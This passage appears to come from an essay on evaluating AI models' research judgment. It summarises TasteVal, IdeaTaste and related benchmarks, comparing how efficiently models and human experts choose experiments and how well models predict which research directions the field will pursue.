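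For some research decisions, we can find out who chose better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave people and AI models eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Participants chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate AI wrote all the code, so programming skill didn't count. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. The final score was the solution's performance on data the participant had never seen.

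At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). An earlier model, Opus 5, roughly matched the best experts on a sample of four of the problems, though it did no better than chance at predicting safety researchers' preferences. A model can therefore choose productive experiments even if it can't predict which proposals researchers will like.

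The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human participants began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, but neither did any of the human solutions.

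They also asked models to predict the outcomes of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and earlier results. The baseline was to guess that each experiment would score the same as the last one, and the models have closed about half the gap between that baseline and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Casper did something similar for sparse autoencoders, and researchers could test human raters in the same way.

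These problems are easier to judge than most alignment research because each has a clear measure of success. In versions of four problems where the models did not know how their work would be scored, Opus 5's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without knowing the scoring, but it is a reason to expect models to do worse on vaguer problems.

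More importantly, the participants did not choose the problems. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research judgment, distinguishes "strategic taste" (choosing which problem to work on) from "tactical taste" (choosing how to approach it). Jaffe and Sherburn measured tactical taste, but a funder choosing between debate and interpretability needs strategic taste. The results of that choice may take ten years to appear.

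*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids the wait by giving models the research literature up to 2025 and checking how closely their proposals match what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models often proposed the topics that researchers went on to study but seldom the specific approaches. Human experts rated the proposals that matched no published paper as the weakest, which suggests that these were mostly poor ideas rather than missed opportunities. But this method rewards a model for predicting what a field will do, whether or not the field's choices are wise. In 2023, for example, a model could have scored well by proposing more work on sparse autoencoders.
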